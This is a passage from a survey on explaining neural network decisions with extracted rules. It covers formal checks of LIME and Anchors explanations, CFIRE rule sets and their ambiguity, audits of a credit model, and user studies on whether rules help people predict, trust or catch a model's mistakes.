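They then checked explanations for every distinct case in five larger datasets. The table gives the share that at least one possible input contradicts, and the average number of conditions:

| Dataset | LIME contradicted | Anchors contradicted | Conditions, Anchors | Conditions, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
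| Compas | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German Credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Most of the explanations were false as universal rules on every dataset except the lending data. However, Anchors does not guarantee universal rules. Its threshold of 95% allows one perturbed input in 20 to get another class, while a single counterexample counts against an explanation in this test. The figure of 99.7% therefore does not mean that the rules usually gave the wrong class. The test also favours LIME, because LIME received the length of a proven explanation as its target, and longer explanations are harder to contradict.

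A fairer test would count how many inputs contradict a rule. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) proposes estimating this by turning the model and the anchor into one logical formula and approximating how many inputs support the explanation, without listing them all.

Some counterexamples also describe impossible cases, such as a husband whose sex is recorded as female. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excludes these with rules learned from the data. Its tests include binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. With impossible cases excluded, correctness was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. But the vast majority of the correct explanations contained unnecessary features, which make an explanation more likely to be correct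 but less informative.

A solver can also repair an incorrect anchor. The 2019 method starts with all the values of the case and first tries to remove those that are not in the anchor, so the result keeps as much of the anchor as possible. Checking an explanation for boosted trees took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds on German Credit. The solver was much slower on neural networks, but checking an anchor before showing it to anyone still seems sensible when the network is small.

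### Assembling a global rule set with CFIRE

Local explanations can also be the raw material for global rules. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, describe a method that does this for each class separately:

1. Take the cases that the network puts in the class, and use LIME, SHAP or another attribution method to find the important features of each.
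2. Find sets of features that are often important together, such as income and debt.
3. Turn each set into a candidate rule with a range for each of its features.
4. Select a small number of rules that cover the cases, each time adding the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered.

CFIRE then combines the rules for all classes. Since it built them separately, rules for different classes may apply to the same case. It settles such conflicts by using the rule with the highest accuracy on the cases used for extraction. Take two invented rules:

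```
IF income > 40,000   THEN approve   (accuracy 95%)
IF debt > 20,000     THEN refuse    (accuracy 90%)
```

For an applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 25,000, both rules apply and CFIRE predicts "approve". Someone who read only the second rule would expect a refusal, because the rules don't look like an ordered list, although in effect they are one.

Müller and colleagues call such conflicts ambiguity, which they measure as the share of cases to which rules for more than one class apply. They trained 50 small networks on each of 14 datasets and used three attribution methods, which gave 2,100 rule models. For four of the datasets, the average results were:

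| Dataset | SHAP: F1 / rules / ambiguity | LIME: F1 / rules / ambiguity | Integrated Gradients: F1 / rules / ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.87 / 23 / 79% | 0.87 / 8 / 30% | 0.85 / 11 / 29% |
| Ionosphere | 0.74 / 2 / 88% | 0.86 / 4 / 32% | 0.74 / 5 / 15% |
| Vehicle | 0.53 / 22 / 46% | 0.52 / 21 / 29% | 0.56 / 17 / 31% |
| Wine | 0.66 / 4 / 7% | 0.70 / 5 / 2% | 0.39 / 5 / 10% |

The F1 score combines how many of the rules' predictions for a class are right with how many members of the class they find. Here it appears to measure fidelity, by comparing the rules' predictions with the network's. On HELOC, the SHAP rules matched the network as well as the LIME rules did, but there were almost three times as many of them and they conflicted on most cases. Rules can therefore score high on fidelity and still be hard to use without a computer. The Wine results also show how much the rules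 can depend on the attribution method.

To reduce ambiguity, Müller and colleagues added a rule selection step, which counts how often each rule determines a prediction and removes the rules that determine the fewest. Removing only rules that never determined a prediction made the rule sets 5% to 16% smaller on average, depending on the attribution method. When they allowed accuracy on the extraction cases to fall by up to 5%, the sets became 31% to 45% smaller and ambiguity fell by 32% to 47%. The average F1 score on new cases fell by less than 0.1%. But on one dataset, AutoUniv, 30% to 50% of cases remained ambiguous.

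Proven rules can't conflict in this way. If one rule guarantees approval and another guarantees refusal, no input can meet the conditions of both. A set of proven rules therefore needs no priorities, but it may have to be very large, as Thrun's was for the robot arm.

### One applicant and one auditor

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. LORE's counterfactual rules directly suggest changes, which the bank can test on the network. An anchor gives conditions under which refusal is very likely, but an applicant who stops meeting one of them may still be refused.

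An applicant can use a proven explanation to see which changes are useless. If income and debt are enough to guarantee the refusal, changing jobs will not help unless it also changes income or debt. To get a different decision, the applicant must change at least one value in every proven explanation. In the example network, any two of the three input values guarantee class 1, so no single change can work, but setting both x₁ and x₃ to 0 does change the class. If a bank gave an applicant only one of the three explanations, the applicant would not learn that a single change cannot work.

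An auditor who reads local explanations needs to choose the right cases to find a problem. Suppose, as in the section on pruning, that zip code changes the decision for five applicants in a thousand. A random sample of 200 applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, so the auditor could read 200 correct explanations without seeing the problem. A global surrogate may also miss the effect of zip code, but exact rules would include it.

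With access to the weights, the auditor can also use a solver to test whether zip code alone can change a decision. The solver receives two copies of the network's equations and looks for two applicants who differ only in zip code but get different decisions. If it proves that no such pair exists, the auditor knows, without reading any rules, that changing only the zip code would not change the decision for any possible applicant. If it finds a pair, the auditor has an example to show the bank and can check whether such applicants exist.

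## Do people understand extracted rules better?

Experiments suggest that rules help people find the feature behind a decision and recognise which of the model's decisions they can predict. There is little evidence that rules help people notice a model's mistakes, and rules may make people follow its wrong advice more often.

Studies often don't separate whether people can predict a network's decisions, notice its mistakes, or trust it. A loan officer who reads that a network refuses applicants with an income of at most 30,000 and debts above 10,000 can predict that it will refuse the next such applicant. To notice that the refusal is a mistake, the officer needs knowledge that isn't in the rule, for example that the applicant has savings that would cover the debt. The officer may also trust the network more just because its decisions come with reasons, without getting better at predicting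 them or catching errors.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Studies with people are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers now use language models instead. But a language model can predict the outputs without using the explanation, so correct predictions don't show that the explanation would help a person.

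### Are shorter rule sets easier to use?

Researchers usually count rules and conditions as a stand-in for comprehensibility. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity actually slow people down. They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing the practice questions. The participants read hand-written rule sets about the food or medicines that suit imaginary aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one input would make a difference. For correct answers, each addition to the rules cost this much time:

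| Addition | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept (a combination of inputs that recurs in the rules) | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Concepts had a significant effect for both subjects, longer conclusions and additional rules for only one, and repetition for neither. A count of rules and conditions would therefore leave out the concepts, which slowed readers most.

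Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster with rules that spelled out a concept each time than with rules that defined it once and then used its name. In decompositional extraction, a hidden unit is a concept of this kind. NeuroRule (1995) replaces the hidden units with conditions on the inputs, which makes the rules longer but probably easier to use. Lage and colleagues cite another study in which intermediate concepts sometimes made prediction faster, but people could recognise those concepts, which is rarely true of hidden units.

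None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the practice questions had already removed people who found the task hard. The longest rule sets had only ten rules, so the experiment can't show how people would cope with hundreds. Questions about a changed input were the hardest. In the experiment on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, and people answered fewer of them correctly. A refused applicant who wonders what to change is asking this kind of question.

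People don't necessarily prefer short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules from four domains and found no preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two domains. They distinguish comprehensibility (people make few mistakes when they apply a model) from plausibility (people accept it as an explanation). For example, a rule that always predicts the most common class is easy to apply but convinces hardly anyone. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that equating comprehensibility with low complexity can lead to models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible.

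### Tables instead of rules

The same content can also be easier to use in one format than in another. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared four formats on a credit-scoring task, measuring accuracy, response time and confidence. According to Lage and colleagues' summary of the study, people were more accurate with decision tables than with the other formats and preferred them.

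Extracted rules can take this form too. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, present knowledge from neural networks for credit scoring in this way. The rules extracted for Function 2 also fit into a small table, once the conditions on commission have become conditions on salary:

| Age | 25,000 to 50,000 | 50,000 to 75,000 | 75,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 125,000 |
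|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | B | A | A | B |
| 40 to 59 | B | B | A | A |
| 60 and over | A | A | B | B |

Everyone with a salary outside these bands is in Group B. The table is no shorter, with twelve cells in place of four rules and a default, but a reader only has to find one row and one column. A table works best with few attributes, since six attributes with four levels each would need 4,096 cells unless many of them could be merged.

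### Predicting the model with anchors and with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the datasets were tabular: Adult, and one about whether released prisoners reoffend. The students first looked at ten of the model's predictions, then at one explanation, and then at two. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases, and were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Each student used Anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other.

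In this table, "correct overall" is the share of cases answered multiplied by the share of those answers that were correct, so it is approximate:

| Data and explanations | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 29.8 s |
| Adult, one LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28.5 s |
| Adult, one anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 13.0 s |
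| Adult, two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 37.8 s |
| Adult, two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 10.5 s |
| Reoffending, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 35.7 s |
| Reoffending, one LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 24.6 s |
| Reoffending, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 14.4 s |
| Reoffending, two LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% | 24.4 s |
| Reoffending, two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% | 19.2 s |

The students were always faster with anchors, but their answers were not always more reliable. Their answers were slightly more reliable with LIME after one explanation on the reoffending data and after two on Adult. Students with LIME also predicted more cases correctly in all four comparisons, because they answered more often.

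Students made fewer confident mistakes with anchors than with LIME. After one explanation on Adult, students with LIME were confidently wrong on about 28% of all cases, while students with an anchor never were. After two explanations on the reoffending data, the shares were 17% with LIME and 2% with anchors. In the other two comparisons, the difference was less than one percentage point. Anchors are therefore better if a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction, and LIME may be better if people have to guess in every case.

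Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. Two expected to be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors, so a reader's opinion of an explanation can be a poor measure of how well it works.

### Noticing mistakes

Rules helped people less with prediction in the experiments in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021). Participants imagined having diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a rule with the threshold that separated this advice from the alternative, and a third saw two similar past situations instead of the rule.

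In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the advice for 30 new ones. Those who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor that decided the advice, although people without explanations named it correctly almost 70% of the time. Rules did not significantly improve predictions of the advice. They made people feel that they understood the system better, but this feeling had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

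The students in the Anchors study could skip cases that their rule did not cover, whereas these participants had to generalise from many separate rules. Seeing a complete rule set might have helped them, but the experiment didn't include one. With only 15 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate improvement.

The second experiment tested whether another 45 people could tell good advice from bad. The system was right in two thirds of the situations, and participants learned during the first 18 situations whether their decisions were correct. Some of the system's thresholds were wrong. For example, temperatures above 26 °C called for more insulin, but the system only took heat into account above 31 °C. The rules showed these thresholds, but people who saw the rules did not make significantly more correct decisions than people who saw no explanations.

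Rules and examples both made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but only just reached significance for rules (p = 0.049). Van der Waa and colleagues also excluded a participant from the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and they report that the exclusion affected the outcome. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that rules persuade people to follow bad advice. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, concludes that explanations based on rules or examples often increase reliance on incorrect predictions.

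People may also fail to notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations for clinical decisions, participants took 36 seconds per case without an explanation and 43 seconds with both kinds. They did not spend significantly more time on cases with an incorrect explanation, so they apparently did not check those cases more carefully.

Trust is easier to increase. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared explanations given as rules, visuals and ordinary language for Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying them. All three raised scores on a trust questionnaire. With rules, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9, and five of the six subscales changed significantly. The changes were small, and two subscale averages were the same before and after to one decimal place. Higher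 scores don't show that people trusted the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

### The risk of false confidence

A surrogate with 90% fidelity can look as definite as an exact rule set. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates because people draw wrong conclusions if they can't tell where the simple model is faithful.

One reply is that rules should be presented with their coverage and fidelity. The Anchors study supports presenting coverage, because the students mostly recognised when a rule did not apply and answered "I don't know". But a rule with clear coverage can still leave most cases unexplained. In a simulation with networks with two layers of 50 units, anchors were right on 93% to 97% of the cases they covered, but each covered only 1% to 17% of cases on average.

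A fidelity figure for each rule, like the intervals of Johansson and colleagues, would be more useful than a single overall figure. None of the experiments described here varied the stated fidelity, so it is uncertain whether people would rely less on a rule with low stated fidelity.

Even perfect fidelity does not protect people from the model's mistakes. The rules in the insulin experiments described the system's thresholds correctly, but some of those thresholds were wrong. A reader who sees "98% fidelity" could easily think the decisions are right 98% of the time. Also reporting each rule's accuracy, as Lu and colleagues did for Function 4, would reduce this risk.

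### From students to experts

The experiments provide only indirect evidence about how well doctors or loan officers would understand extracted rules. The participants were mostly students or members of the public. Lage et al. and van der Waa et al. wrote their rules by hand, and anchors explain one prediction at a time.

The findings on reading speed are the most likely to apply to experts, because participants only had to follow the rules. Of the 21 effects that were significant for food or medicines, 19 clearly went in the same direction for both. The results for Anchors depend more on the type of data. In the part of the study where a model answered questions about pictures, the conditions were words in the question, such as "what". Students were right on 93% and 99% of the cases they answered with anchors, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. The advantage was less consistent on the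 tabular data, where a condition may be a range of ages or working hours.

Experts and novices may also want different things from an explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), experts tended to value technical detail and signs of how reliable the model was, while novices responded better to stories and examples. This suggests that experts would welcome fidelity figures, but the study relied on participants' own reports of trust, so it doesn't show that experts would use the figures well.

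Experts should be better at noticing mistakes, because they can compare a rule with what they know. A loan officer would question a rule that refuses people because their income is too high. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite evidence that experts find rules more acceptable when the rules respect known relationships. But acceptability can be misleading when the rules are meant to explain a network. If the network does refuse people because their income is too high, the rule the officer finds least acceptable reveals the problem.
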